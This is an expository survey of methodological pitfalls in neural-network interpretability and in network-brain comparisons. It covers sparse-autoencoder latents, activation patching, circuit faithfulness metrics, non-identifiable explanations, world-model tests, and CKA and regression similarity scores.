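The study accepted latents with an enrichment above 4. It tested this threshold on four null candidates for each SAE, including a random direction and a noisy copy of a real latent. None of the 16 candidates scored above 1.2. The study acknowledges that this is a weak test, because even the noisy copies lost nearly all of the original latents' enrichment, which was above 130.

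The next step was ablation. For each SAE, the study took the 150 most enriched latents, subtracted each one's contribution from the network's activity on new text, and measured how much the prediction loss rose where the concept came next (ΔL_C) and elsewhere (ΔL_other). It counted a latent as supported if ΔL_C was positive and

(ΔL_C − ΔL_other) / standard error > 1.96.

Of the 405 latents that the study could test and match with controls, ablation supported an effect on the prediction of the latent's concept for 45%. The controls were latents with similar activity but different concepts, and when tested on the accepted latent's concept, only 0.5% showed such support. Enrichment therefore helps identify latents that affect the prediction of their concept, but a researcher who claimed that all 405 do so would have had support from this test for fewer than half.

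The remaining 55% are not all errors. The study checked its ablation test by removing the direction that should matter most for predicting each concept. In Pythia-160M, the test detected 90% of these directions. In one layer of Pythia-410M, removing them usually hurt other predictions more than predictions of the concept, so failing the test there is weak evidence against a latent. Adding a latent's direction where the latent was normally inactive helped predict the concept in 65% of cases, and 70% of the latents passed at least one of the two tests. Some latents may have counterparts that carry the same information, as the sentiment neuron did, so removing one makes little difference.

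The figures also depend on choices in the analysis. The plan was fixed in advance, but several steps were revised after a first run gave 0.46 for accepted latents and 0.07 for controls. The revised figure for accepted latents barely changed, at 0.45, but the figure for controls fell to 0.005, partly because the new version used three controls per latent and took their majority verdict. Using only the first control would have given 0.02. Another 191 latents were excluded because their concept was too rare in the test text. For 118 of these, the concept was the "send" in "Townsend", a name that appeared in only one article of the text used to choose concepts. Counting such latents as unsupported lowers the figure for accepted latents from 0.45 to 0.31.

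### Where trained and random networks separate

Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones, and they cite two earlier results that showed a difference. Bricken and colleagues found that explanation scores clearly distinguished trained from random single-layer transformers. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from networks trained on chess than from random ones.

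The chess result fits the proposed cause. A rare word is sparse and meaningful before any network processes it, but a list of chess moves does not explicitly mark a knight fork. Heap and colleagues also note that useful concepts in board games need not be sparse. If so, a random network would have less sparse, meaningful structure to pass on from its input, and interpretable latents would be better evidence of learning in games than in language.

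Other measures also distinguish trained from random networks on language. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-1B before and after the model's own training. The explanation scores differed only slightly, but the SAEs on the trained network did much better at sparse probing and at removing an unwanted cue from a classifier, such as gender from one meant to recognise professions. Some of this advantage comes from the networks themselves, since a probe on the layer's full activity reached 94% accuracy in the trained network and 84% in the random one, which is consistent with the representation being learned. The random network scored higher on one measure of how cleanly latents separate concepts, though Karvonen and colleagues warn that this measure is unsuitable for comparing networks.

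*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that SAEs trained on Pythia-70M resembled other SAEs for the same model more closely than SAEs trained on a randomised copy did. The slight similarity for the randomised copy probably came from latents for single tokens.

The best reason to take some latents seriously is that changing them changes what a model does. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) studies how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". Makelov, Lange and Nanda built a reference dictionary from labels for the two names and their order, then tried to edit this information using SAE latents. The latents were interpretable and gave some control over the model's answer, but less than the reference dictionary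 did. When two relevant facts were present, the SAEs tended to learn only the one with the slightly larger effect on the model's activations.

Such edits are evidence about the latents edited, but not about the thousands of others in the same dictionary. The soft-frozen results also show that an edit can succeed with directions that stay close to random ones. A researcher who wants to build a circuit from latents therefore has to test each one.

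### Larger models

Most of the networks in these experiments are old and small. GPT-2 small dates from 2019 and Pythia from 2023. Heap and colleagues' largest network has 6.9 billion parameters, and the largest in the enrichment experiment has 410 million. Korznikov and colleagues' frozen-dictionary comparisons used models released in 2024 with at most 8 billion parameters. SAEs exist for considerably larger models, including GPT-4 and the biggest models in the Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 families, but none of these three studies covers them.

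In Heap and colleagues' results, the gap in explanation scores between trained and random networks narrowed as the models grew, which gives no reason to expect the scores to become more discriminating with size. Larger trained models may well have more abstract latents, but an average of explanation scores would not reveal them. Outside researchers can repeat the comparison on Gemma 3, though not on GPT-4, whose weights are not public. Each randomised network needs its own SAEs. Testing frozen dictionaries takes less compute because the network stays the same. Each SAE in Korznikov and colleagues' study took about 12 hours to train on a single GPU.

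## Testing whether the network uses the representation

A probe or a sparse autoencoder can show that a network's activity carries information about a variable, but not that the network uses it. Testing whether the network uses the information requires an intervention, such as editing Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board. Interventions are better evidence of use than decoding is, but they give researchers new choices about which activity to change, what to replace it with and how to score the result.

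### Ablation, patching and interchange interventions

Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c. One hidden unit holds a + b, and the output is that unit's value plus c. For the inputs 1, 2 and 3, the unit holds 3 and the output is 6.

Ablation overwrites the unit's activity to remove its information. Setting the unit to zero changes the output to 3. Setting it to its average over many inputs, say 8, changes the output to 11. Either result shows that the network needs the unit here, but doesn't show what the unit represents.

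Activation patching replaces the unit's value with its value from another input. For the inputs 4, 5 and 6, the unit holds 9. Copying this 9 into the first run gives 9 + 3 = 12.

An interchange intervention copies a unit's activation from a run on one input into a run on another, then compares the output with the prediction of a specific algorithm. Suppose the activation comes from a run with a = 4 and b = 5 and is patched into a run with b = 2 and c = 3. If the network first computes a + b in that unit and then adds c, the output should be 9 + 3 = 12. If the unit holds only a, and b reaches the output by another path, the output should be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. The patch can therefore distinguish the two hypotheses, whereas ablation shows only that the unit matters. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs for which the patched network's output matches the algorithm's prediction.

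A variable in a real network is often spread over many units, so distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to learn which directions in a layer's activity to swap. The training aims to make the network's outputs after the swap match the algorithm's predictions as often as possible.

### What to corrupt and what to measure

In language models, patching usually takes three runs. In an example from *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023), the first run uses a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the second uses a corrupted one, "The Colosseum is in". The third run uses the corrupted prompt but restores one component's activity from the clean run. If the model now outputs "Paris", that component helps to produce the answer.

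Some researchers corrupt the prompt by swapping the name, and others by adding random noise to the name's embedding. This choice affected where GPT-2 XL seemed to recall facts. The effect of restoring the feedforward (MLP) layers peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak nearly disappeared with swapped names. Zhang and Nanda found peaks two to five times higher with noise, depending on how many neighbouring layers they restored together.

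They suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal workings as well as removing the name. Their evidence comes from indirect object identification, the task of completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". GPT-2 small has attention heads (parts of an attention layer that copy information between positions) that normally direct 58% of their attention to the right name, here Mary. Swapping the names left this behaviour intact but reversed the names' roles. Noise split the attention between the two names, 26% to one and 21% to the other.

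The choice of measure can also affect which heads are counted as important. Some heads are harmful, meaning that they reduce the model's preference for the right name. After a swap, the average probability of the original answer was only 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as important if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average, which here meant a drop of 0.027. They missed one of the two known harmful heads because it caused a drop of only 0.022. They detected both when they used the logit difference, which is the gap between the model's scores for the two names before the scores are converted into probabilities.

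They recommend swapped names and logit differences for these reasons. There is no similar rule for which word to corrupt. Corrupting the second mention of John missed most of the three heads that copy the right name to the output, while corrupting both Mary and the first mention of John revealed all three with almost every method. Neither result is wrong, because each corruption traces different information through the model.

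### Circuits and faithfulness

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that a researcher proposes as the mechanism for some behaviour. Its faithfulness is the degree to which it reproduces the full network's behaviour when the researcher ablates everything else. For indirect object identification, the usual score is

100 × (logit difference with only the circuit intact) / (logit difference of the full network).

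A score of 100% means that the circuit's output favors the right name as strongly as the full network's output does. A score above 100% means that it favors the right name more strongly, and a negative score means that it favors the wrong name.

The best-known circuit for this task, which Kevin Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, originally had a faithfulness score of 87%. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) kept the circuit fixed and varied the test. The score rose substantially when they ablated connections instead of whole components. It fell when they replaced activity with values from another prompt instead of an average, and when they ablated at every word position instead of only those outside the circuit. When they ablated connections at specific positions, which best matches the original hypothesis, the median score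 was well over 100%.

A circuit's score also depends on whether researchers average across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the full network's. Suppose that the full network's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. The ratio of the averages is 2/2.25, or 89%. The average of the ratios is (75% + 200%)/2, or 138%. Kevin Wang and colleagues used the ratio of averages, and Miller and colleagues got much higher scores for the same circuit with the average of ratios. Scores on some single prompts reached tens of thousands of per cent, so an average near 100% can hide prompts where the score is far too low or far too high.

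Nobody knows the true circuit in a trained network, so it's hard to say which of these scores is right. Miller and colleagues therefore used tiny transformers compiled from known programs. One program computes what proportion of the characters so far are "x", using information about each character's position. Setting the connection that carries this information to zero breaks the program, but replacing its activity with activity from another text changes nothing, because the position information is the same for every text. The connection therefore counts as part of the circuit under the first kind of ablation but not the second.

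The choice of ablation also affected an earlier comparison of three automatic methods for finding circuits. The methods replaced activations with those from other inputs, but the reference circuits assumed that activations were set to zero, so the methods appeared to make mistakes. When the reference circuits matched the methods' own ablation, all three scored perfectly. Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. A researcher studying how GPT-2 comes to produce a name at all should set activations to zero, whereas averages over similar sentences suit the narrower question of how it produces one name rather than another.

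### Many explanations that pass the same test

Even with a fixed test, several incompatible explanations may pass equally well. The explanation is then non-identifiable, meaning we cannot tell from the evidence which one is correct.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, measured how often this happens by using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two inputs and two hidden layers of three units each, and computed exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. They ran every possible circuit in the network on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then searched for ways to label each circuit's units as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that were consistent with the units' activity. They found 45,543 such labellings, an average of 536 per circuit.

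Starting from the algorithm gave a similar result. They wrote down two ways to compute XOR from simpler gates and searched for groups of units that could hold the intermediate values. They found 159 placements with perfect interchange accuracy, including some for each algorithm. At most one of the two algorithms can describe how the network computes XOR, but both pass the test.

The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two to five units, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, up to about four gates.

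XOR is an extreme case because it has only four different inputs. Apart from noise, a hidden unit therefore takes at most four values, and a researcher can often divide them into "0" and "1" in more than one consistent way. A richer task would rule out many of these labellings. The standalone test is also lenient, since a circuit that can compute XOR by itself may not be the one that drives the full network. However, Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They leave open whether the problem matters. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network may be content with any explanation that works, but anyone who claims that the network computes XOR in one particular way has to rule out the alternatives.

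### Alignment maps that do the work themselves

Interchange interventions also require researchers to choose an alignment map, the function that translates a network's activity into the variables of the proposed algorithm. DAS uses a linear map, but the formal definition of a network implementing an algorithm doesn't require one. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when the map can be nonlinear.

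"The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma" proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, some map aligns any network that solves a task with any algorithm for that task. The main assumptions are that each layer's activity still distinguishes all inputs and that some pattern of activity in each layer can produce each output. A sufficiently flexible map can then identify the inputs from the activity, compute what the algorithm would answer if one of its variables took its value from a different input, and insert a pattern that makes the later layers give that answer. The map is then doing the algorithm's computation itself, as an overly powerful probe can.

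The proof shows only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn one. On the name task, non-linear maps reached 100% interchange accuracy on held-out sentences with Pythia language models whose weights were still random. For the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every stage of training, although the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000. The accuracy of linear maps instead followed the model's own performance and approached 100% only when training was complete.

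This is a good reason to prefer linear maps, which at least let the test distinguish a network that has learned the task from one that has not. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) adds that nobody had yet found a variable that a pretrained large language model uses in a non-linear form, though small recurrent networks do have such variables. But researchers mostly search with linear methods, so the absence of examples is weaker support than it sounds. Flexible maps also have practical limits. On one of Sutter and colleagues' tasks, even the non-linear maps stayed near 50% accuracy for one algorithm, probably because they were too small.

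### Too little evidence or redundant pathways

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two causes of non-identifiability. One is underspecification, where the evidence is too weak to choose among the explanations a researcher allows. Sutter and colleagues' flexible maps fit this description well. The remedy is to allow fewer explanations, for example by limiting the map to linear functions.

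The other cause is overdetermination, where several pathways in the network are each sufficient for the behaviour. Suppose the adding network has two units that both hold a + b, and its output is the larger of the two plus c. Ablating either unit changes nothing, so a researcher might conclude that neither matters. A circuit with either unit alone scores 100%. More examples of the same kind won't distinguish the two circuits, because both work.

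A more informative intervention solves the problem here. With both units at 3, raising one to 9 changes the output from 6 to 12, but lowering it to 1 leaves the output at 6. These results reveal the second unit and the rule that combines the two. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also notes that a researcher cannot solve either problem by narrowing the set of tests, since every explanation that passed the larger set will also pass the smaller one.

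### The dispute over subspace patching

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argued that a patch can change behaviour as predicted through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. Their example is a network that copies its input x. Its three hidden units hold (x, 0, x), and its output is

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x.

The third unit carries the signal. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero.

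We now patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the direction v = (0.71, 0.71, 0), which combines the first two units. The hidden states are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1), and their difference along v is 4 × 0.71 = 2.83. Adding 2.83v to (1, 0, 1) gives (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the output for an input of 5 even though the patch leaves the third unit unchanged, because variation in the ineffective first unit activates the silent second unit.

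Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. They used DAS to look for a direction that encodes which of the two names comes first. They scored each patch by the percentage by which it reduced the model's preference for the right name.

| What they patched | Reduction in preference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer 8 | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
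| The same direction, without the part that cannot affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction, without the corresponding part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Removing the ineffective part of each direction destroyed most of the effect in the MLP layer but little of it in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Makelov and colleagues therefore accept the residual-stream direction as one the model uses and call the MLP direction an illusion.

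In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who include developers of DAS, rejected the label "illusion". They consider a search to have failed if the direction it finds flips only 4.2% of answers. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components usually share a signal, so one that shifts the preference by nearly half is important even if it can't flip the answer alone. Both groups agree that the information about name order is in the residual stream after layer 8, where Wu and colleagues flipped about 70% of answers.

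Wu and colleagues also object that a faithful direction can fail the test. In the copying network, the direction of the third unit is (0, 0, 1). Removing the part that cannot affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a patch along this vector keeps only 20% of the original effect. But the vector's length is 0.45, whereas patches normally use vectors of length 1. When it is rescaled to length 1, the patch keeps the full effect. The same is true of the corresponding part of the misleading direction, because only one direction can affect this network's output. This supports a weaker objection, that the test cannot separate the good direction from the misleading one in this network. In GPT-2's MLP layer, 768 of the 3,072 dimensions can affect the output, so the test has more directions to distinguish.

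Their criticism of another experiment, on factual recall, is stronger. Makelov and colleagues learned a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, and a direction that has to work on only one pair can succeed in many uninteresting ways.

### When a part has more effect than the whole

The table also shows that patching one direction in the MLP layer reduced the preference by 46.7%, yet patching the whole layer, which includes that direction, increased it by 8%. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, proved that the effects of perpendicular parts add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of the whole. Patching the rest of the layer would then increase the preference by about 55%, more than offsetting the reduction from the one direction.

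DAS tends to find such parts because its usual training objective keeps rewarding a larger effect. In a sentiment task with the small language model Qwen2.5-0.5B, swapping the whole state just before the output had exactly the same effect as swapping the input, while swapping one learned direction had three times that effect. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS to match the effect of swapping the input instead of maximising it, most of the excess disappeared. They found this pattern across fourteen models. A larger effect from a learned direction is therefore not evidence of a better explanation, and researchers should also report the effect of patching the whole state, which requires no training.

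Patches can also create activity that never occurs naturally, such as (3, 2, 1) in the copying network. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, showed that even simple patches do this. For example, if natural states fill a circle of radius 1, taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. The paper also measured such departures in language models for three common methods, including DAS and sparse autoencoders.

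Whether a patched state's departure from natural states matters depends on the claim. A departure that has no effect on later layers doesn't weaken a claim about overall behaviour, but one that activates a usually inactive pathway weakens a claim about the normal mechanism. Grant and colleagues added a penalty to DAS that kept patched states closer to natural ones without changing its accuracy in a 7-billion-parameter language model. This shows that a patch can sometimes succeed without a large departure, though it doesn't rule out harmful ones.

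### Two accounts of group multiplication

Researchers can also disagree about a network's algorithm even when both sides have causal evidence. This happened with group multiplication, a generalisation of modular addition. In one example, the network is given two permutations (reorderings) of five items, a and b, and must identify ab, the result of applying b and then a.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that networks compose two permutations, a and b, by representing each as a matrix, multiplying the matrices and comparing the product with each possible answer c. The score for c is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of M(a)M(b)M(c)⁻¹. For ordinary permutation matrices of five items, the trace counts the items that end up where they started, so it is 5 for the right answer and at most 3 for any other. Networks can also use other sets of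 matrices that follow the same multiplication rule. Chughtai and colleagues found that this family of algorithms covered all their networks, but the circuits and the order in which they developed varied arbitrarily. They checked their account with ablations.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied networks with one hidden layer and described a different algorithm, which relies on cosets. These are sets of permutations that share a certain property, such as moving item 1 to position 3. If b moves item 1 to position 3, and a moves whatever is in position 3 to position 5, then ab moves item 1 to position 5. Enough such facts identify ab without any matrix multiplication. They too confirmed their account with interventions.

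The two accounts are hard to separate because a permutation matrix is a table of such facts, and multiplying two matrices chains the facts together. Ablating the activity that carries the facts should therefore damage performance under either account.

*Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024), by Wilson Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, draws on both earlier explanations to give a more complete one, and tests it more strictly by turning it into a mathematical proof of a network's minimum accuracy. If the explanation leaves out something important, the proof guarantees little. For permutations of five items, the new explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the trained networks, while the earlier explanations alone gave no useful guarantee. This is good evidence that the earlier explanations were incomplete, though more than half of the networks still lack a strong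 guarantee.

### Testing the consequences of a world model

Another approach is to work out how a network would behave if it had the right model of the world, and test for that behaviour directly. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The networks almost always proposed legal turns, and a probe could usually recover the current intersection from their activity. By the standards of most work on world models, these results would be enough to conclude that the networks had a map of the city.

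The researchers then ran two tests of whether the networks used a representation of the street map. A network that does should accept the same continuations after two routes that lead to the same place. If the routes lead to different places, it should accept some continuation after one that it rejects after the other. The networks often failed these tests. Maps that the researchers reconstructed from the generated routes contained streets that don't exist, some of them passing over others. Vafa told MIT News that closing 1% of the streets cut accuracy from nearly 100% to 67%.

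The training data made a large difference. Networks trained on random walks through the city handled detours much better than those trained on efficient routes. A network trained on random Othello games did well on the two tests, while one trained on championship games did poorly. Efficient routes and expert games leave out many situations, so a network can predict them well without a complete map. The tests are also strict, because a network with an accurate map could fail if its predictions also depended on how it had reached the current place.

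Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, applied the idea to physics. They trained a transformer to predict the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems, which it did accurately. Then they trained it further on a small amount of data to predict the forces on the planets. A network that had learned Newton's laws should do this well. But the predictions were poor, and a search for a formula to describe the predicted forces produced a different, incorrect law of gravity for each sample of solar systems. Further training of Othello networks suggested that they tended to group boards by their legal next moves instead of by the full position.

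This is evidence about what a network can easily learn next, which is different from what its activity contains. A network can also predict an orbit without using forces. Because a planet's path is close to an ellipse, the network can fit an ellipse to past positions and continue along it.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility in *From Kepler to Newton*. They changed the transformer to predict positions as continuous numbers and added noise to its inputs during training so that small errors would not accumulate. The transformer then learned to fit ellipses. When they also restricted its attention to the most recent positions, it developed representations of Newtonian forces instead. The restriction makes it hard to fit an ellipse to a long stretch of orbit, while a force law needs only the current position and velocity. The earlier failure was therefore not a general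 limit of transformers trained on prediction. But the force representation depended on both the attention window and the task, and a researcher who trained only the last version could easily have credited the task alone.

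## Comparing a network's representations with a brain's

Neuroscientists also judge trained networks by how closely their activity resembles recordings from a brain. If networks trained on one task match the recordings better than networks trained on another, researchers often infer that the brain has adapted to the first task. The evidence is usually a single score from either regression, which predicts the recordings from the network's activity, or similarity analysis, which tests whether stimuli that produce similar activity in the network also do so in the brain. A network can score well on either for reasons unrelated to its task.

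### Predicting recordings by regression

The researcher shows the same n stimuli to the network and to an animal or a person. One layer's activity forms a table X with a row for each stimulus and a column for each unit. A ridge regression predicts the responses of one neuron, or of one voxel (a small block of tissue in a brain scan), from this table. This is a linear probe with recorded responses in place of facts such as a city's latitude. The researcher repeats the fit for every neuron or voxel, tests it on stimuli left out of the fit, and averages the results. The score is either R² or the correlation between predicted and actual responses. Papers often call it a brain score or neural predictivity.

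Researchers commonly fit every layer and report the best one. They also choose how strongly to penalize large weights. This matters most when there are more units than stimuli, because a regression without a penalty can then fit the training responses exactly, including their noise. Researchers also choose which stimuli to leave out of the fit, and in language studies this choice turned out to matter more than any other.

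The last step is usually a correction for noise. A brain responds differently each time it receives the same stimulus, so even a perfect model could not predict the recordings perfectly. Researchers estimate the highest achievable score, called the noise ceiling, and divide the model's score by it. *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (2026) takes the common approach of choosing the best layer and dividing its score by the ceiling. When recordings are noisy, a small error in the estimated ceiling can change the result a great deal. For example, a raw correlation of 0.12 becomes 0.80 if the ceiling is estimated at 0.15, but 1.00 if it is estimated at 0.12.

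Some researchers use other brains as the reference instead. In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) calculated two references for ten people who watched short videos. The stricter one predicts each person's recordings from the average of the other nine people's recordings, and averaging cancels much of the noise. The more lenient one predicts them from just one other person's recordings. A network said to predict a brain "as well as another brain does" may have matched only the more lenient reference.

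### Similarity scores

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares a network with a brain without fitting a regression. For every pair of stimuli, the researcher computes a dissimilarity in each system, usually 1 minus the correlation between the two activity patterns. The RSA score is the correlation between the network's dissimilarities and the brain's. Suppose the stimuli are two faces and a house. In the brain, the dissimilarity is 0.2 between the faces, 0.9 between the first face and the house, and 0.8 between the second face and the house. In the network, the corresponding values are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6. The RSA score is 0.95, even though the house is more similar to the second face in the brain and to the first face in the network.

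Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares two tables of activity, X and Y, directly. After subtracting each column's average, the linear version is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The numerator is large if units in one system vary together with units in the other, and the denominator keeps the score between 0 and 1.

The choice between regression, RSA and CKA is a degree of freedom. Höfling and colleagues note that different measures rank the same models differently, and that researchers often don't say why they chose a particular measure.

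### What a rotation leaves unchanged

A CKA score doesn't change if we rotate one system's activity, which means replacing its units with weighted combinations of them that preserve all distances between activity patterns. This is useful because we have no reason to expect the fifth unit of a network to correspond to the fifth neuron in a recording. But for the same reason, a high CKA score can't support a claim about single units, or about which pattern in one system corresponds to which pattern in the other.

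*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* demonstrates this with pairs of representations from language models. The study fitted a linear map from one representation to the other, then rotated the map at random, which destroys the correspondence. R² fell to about −0.96. This is close to the expected value, because predictions that vary as much as the target but are unrelated to it have a squared error of about twice the target's variance, which gives an R² of about 1 − 2 = −1. CKA did not change, and could not have, because its formula does not use the map.

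The experiment shows a misuse of CKA, not a defect in it. When a map needed only an R² or a CKA above 0.5 to be accepted, 12 of 20 deliberately wrong maps passed. The study's alternative test altered one model's activity, used the map to transfer the change to a second model, and checked whether the second model's output changed in the same way. This test rejected every wrong map and accepted the genuine one in all four Pythia configurations, but neuroscientists can rarely run such a test on a brain.

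### Similarity by chance

A more practical problem is that CKA gives unrelated systems a score above zero. If X and Y are independent, the entries of XᵀY average zero, but CKA sums their squares, which don't, and a wider network adds more entries to the sum. For random activity spread evenly over d dimensions in each system, CKA is about d/(n + d), where n is the number of stimuli. With n = 1,000, that is 0.09 for d = 100 and 0.50 for d = 1,000.

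Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose a correction that works for any similarity score. They shuffle the rows of one table, so that the activity for each stimulus is paired with activity for some other stimulus, and recompute the score. After 200 shuffles, they take the value τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

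(score − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if the original score is below τ. A CKA of 0.60 with τ = 0.50 becomes 0.20.

Selecting the best layer adds another upward bias. Two 40-layer networks have 1,600 pairs of layers to compare, and the highest of 1,600 chance scores will be well above their average. Calibrating each pair separately doesn't remove this bias. Gröger and colleagues therefore shuffle the stimuli, search all the pairs again, and compare the reported maximum with the maxima from the shuffled data.

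They applied the correction to a well-known claim that image and language models become more alike as they improve. Across 204 pairs of models, the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration, and the scores no longer rose systematically with model size. But another measure, the share of each item's ten nearest neighbours that two models have in common, kept its correlation of about 0.85. Chance agreement on this measure is 10/(n − 1), where n is the number of items, or about 1% for the study's 1,024 items, regardless of network width. So the models converge in which items they place close together, but not detectably in how they arrange the items overall.

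These experiments compared networks with each other, but the same biases apply to comparisons with brains. Rahbar (2026), in *The Score Is Not the Structure*, trained language models to increase their CKA with brain scans of people reading 627 sentences, which raised the score from 0.10 to 0.34. Training towards targets that no longer matched the sentences still gave scores of up to 0.31, so most of the increase did not depend on how the brain responded to particular sentences. Rahbar scored the models on the sentences used in training, so the results don't show whether the change carries over to new ones.

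Shuffling is harder to do properly with brain recordings than with separate images. It assumes that, if two systems are unrelated, every pairing of their rows is equally likely. Successive scans of someone listening to a story resemble each other, which violates this assumption, so a researcher has to shuffle whole blocks of time instead of single scans.

### The puzzle of the mouse recordings

Nayebi and colleagues (2021) used regression to compare path-integrating networks with neurons in the medial entorhinal cortex of mice, where grid cells are found. The networks explained nearly as much of the variance in one mouse's neurons as other mice's neurons did, which looks like strong evidence that the networks are good models of this part of the brain.

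Schaeffer and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that these networks used the disputed difference-of-softmaxes targets, contained few grid cells and formed only one module. They asked how such networks could predict the mouse recordings so well, but could not check the analysis because its code was not public.

Part of the answer may be that regression can match a grid cell with a weighted sum of units even if none of them resembles one, because striped maps can add up to a hexagonal lattice. A high score can therefore show that the recorded responses can be reconstructed from the network's activity without showing that its units are tuned like neurons.

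Schaeffer and colleagues suggested a more general explanation. A network whose activity varies in many independent ways offers the regression more patterns to combine, and may fit almost any recording better for that reason alone. They measured this variety with the participation ratio. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the activity along its principal axes (perpendicular directions along which it varies independently), the ratio is

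(Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ².

If three axes have variances of 4, 4 and 4, the participation ratio is 12²/(4² + 4² + 4²) = 144/48 = 3, so the activity varies equally along all three. If the variances are 10, 1 and 1, the ratio is 144/102, or about 1.4. If one axis has all the variance, the ratio is 1.

### Evidence for and against the dimensionality explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues trained the five architectures from the mouse study and compared their participation ratios with the published scores. Networks with higher ratios had higher scores. They warned that this was not yet strong evidence, because they had compared only a few architectures, which also differed in other ways.

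Schaeffer and colleagues also predicted that the same relationship would appear in other species and senses. In their 2023 follow-up, they report that two independent groups had found it: Elmoznino and Bonner in the visual cortex of macaques, and Tuckute and colleagues in the human auditory cortex. In all three cases, the score rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the dimensionality. They also cite a theory by Canatar and colleagues in which a network can predict another system well if the variances of its activity are suitably distributed, even if the two share no mechanism.

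High dimensionality alone is not enough to predict brain activity. A thousand random numbers for each stimulus would have a very high participation ratio but would not predict responses to new stimuli. The extra dimensions have to vary with the stimuli in a way that carries over from the training data to the test data. This may be easy in an arena, where nearby places produce similar activity, so any rich collection of smooth maps could predict the activity at a missing place from the activity around it. It is much harder with unrelated photographs, so a high-dimensional network that succeeds with them has probably learned something useful about images. High dimensionality could also be a real similarity between the network and the brain, if the brain's activity is high-dimensional too.

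Later studies of language count against dimensionality as a complete explanation. Parra (2026), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, still found correlations between language models and brain scans after reducing the dimensionality of the data, and found them only for models trained on human language. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) reports that neither intrinsic dimensionality, a related measure, nor surprisal, which measures how unexpected each word is, reproduced the way scores change from layer to layer. This result raises doubts about both the dimensionality explanation and the view that brains and models match because both predict the next word.

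Researchers can also test whether the procedure identifies the right model when they already know which one it is. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) included the correct network among the candidates and, according to Schaeffer and colleagues, regression identified it poorly. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* applied this test to human judgments about which of three objects is the odd one out. The study used each of twenty vision models to generate artificial judgments, then fitted all twenty models to each set. The best-fitting model was not always the one that had generated the data.

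### Language models and shuffled sentences

In the most cited comparison of language models with brains, Schrimpf and colleagues (2021) tested 43 models on three sets of brain recordings. GPT2-XL, which has about 1.5 billion parameters, predicted the recordings best, and in one dataset it accounted for 100% of the variance that could be explained given the noise ceiling. Models that were better at predicting the next word also predicted the recordings better, and Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that prediction shapes how the brain understands language. Models with random weights also did surprisingly well, which the researchers took as a sign that the transformer architecture itself is somewhat brain-like.

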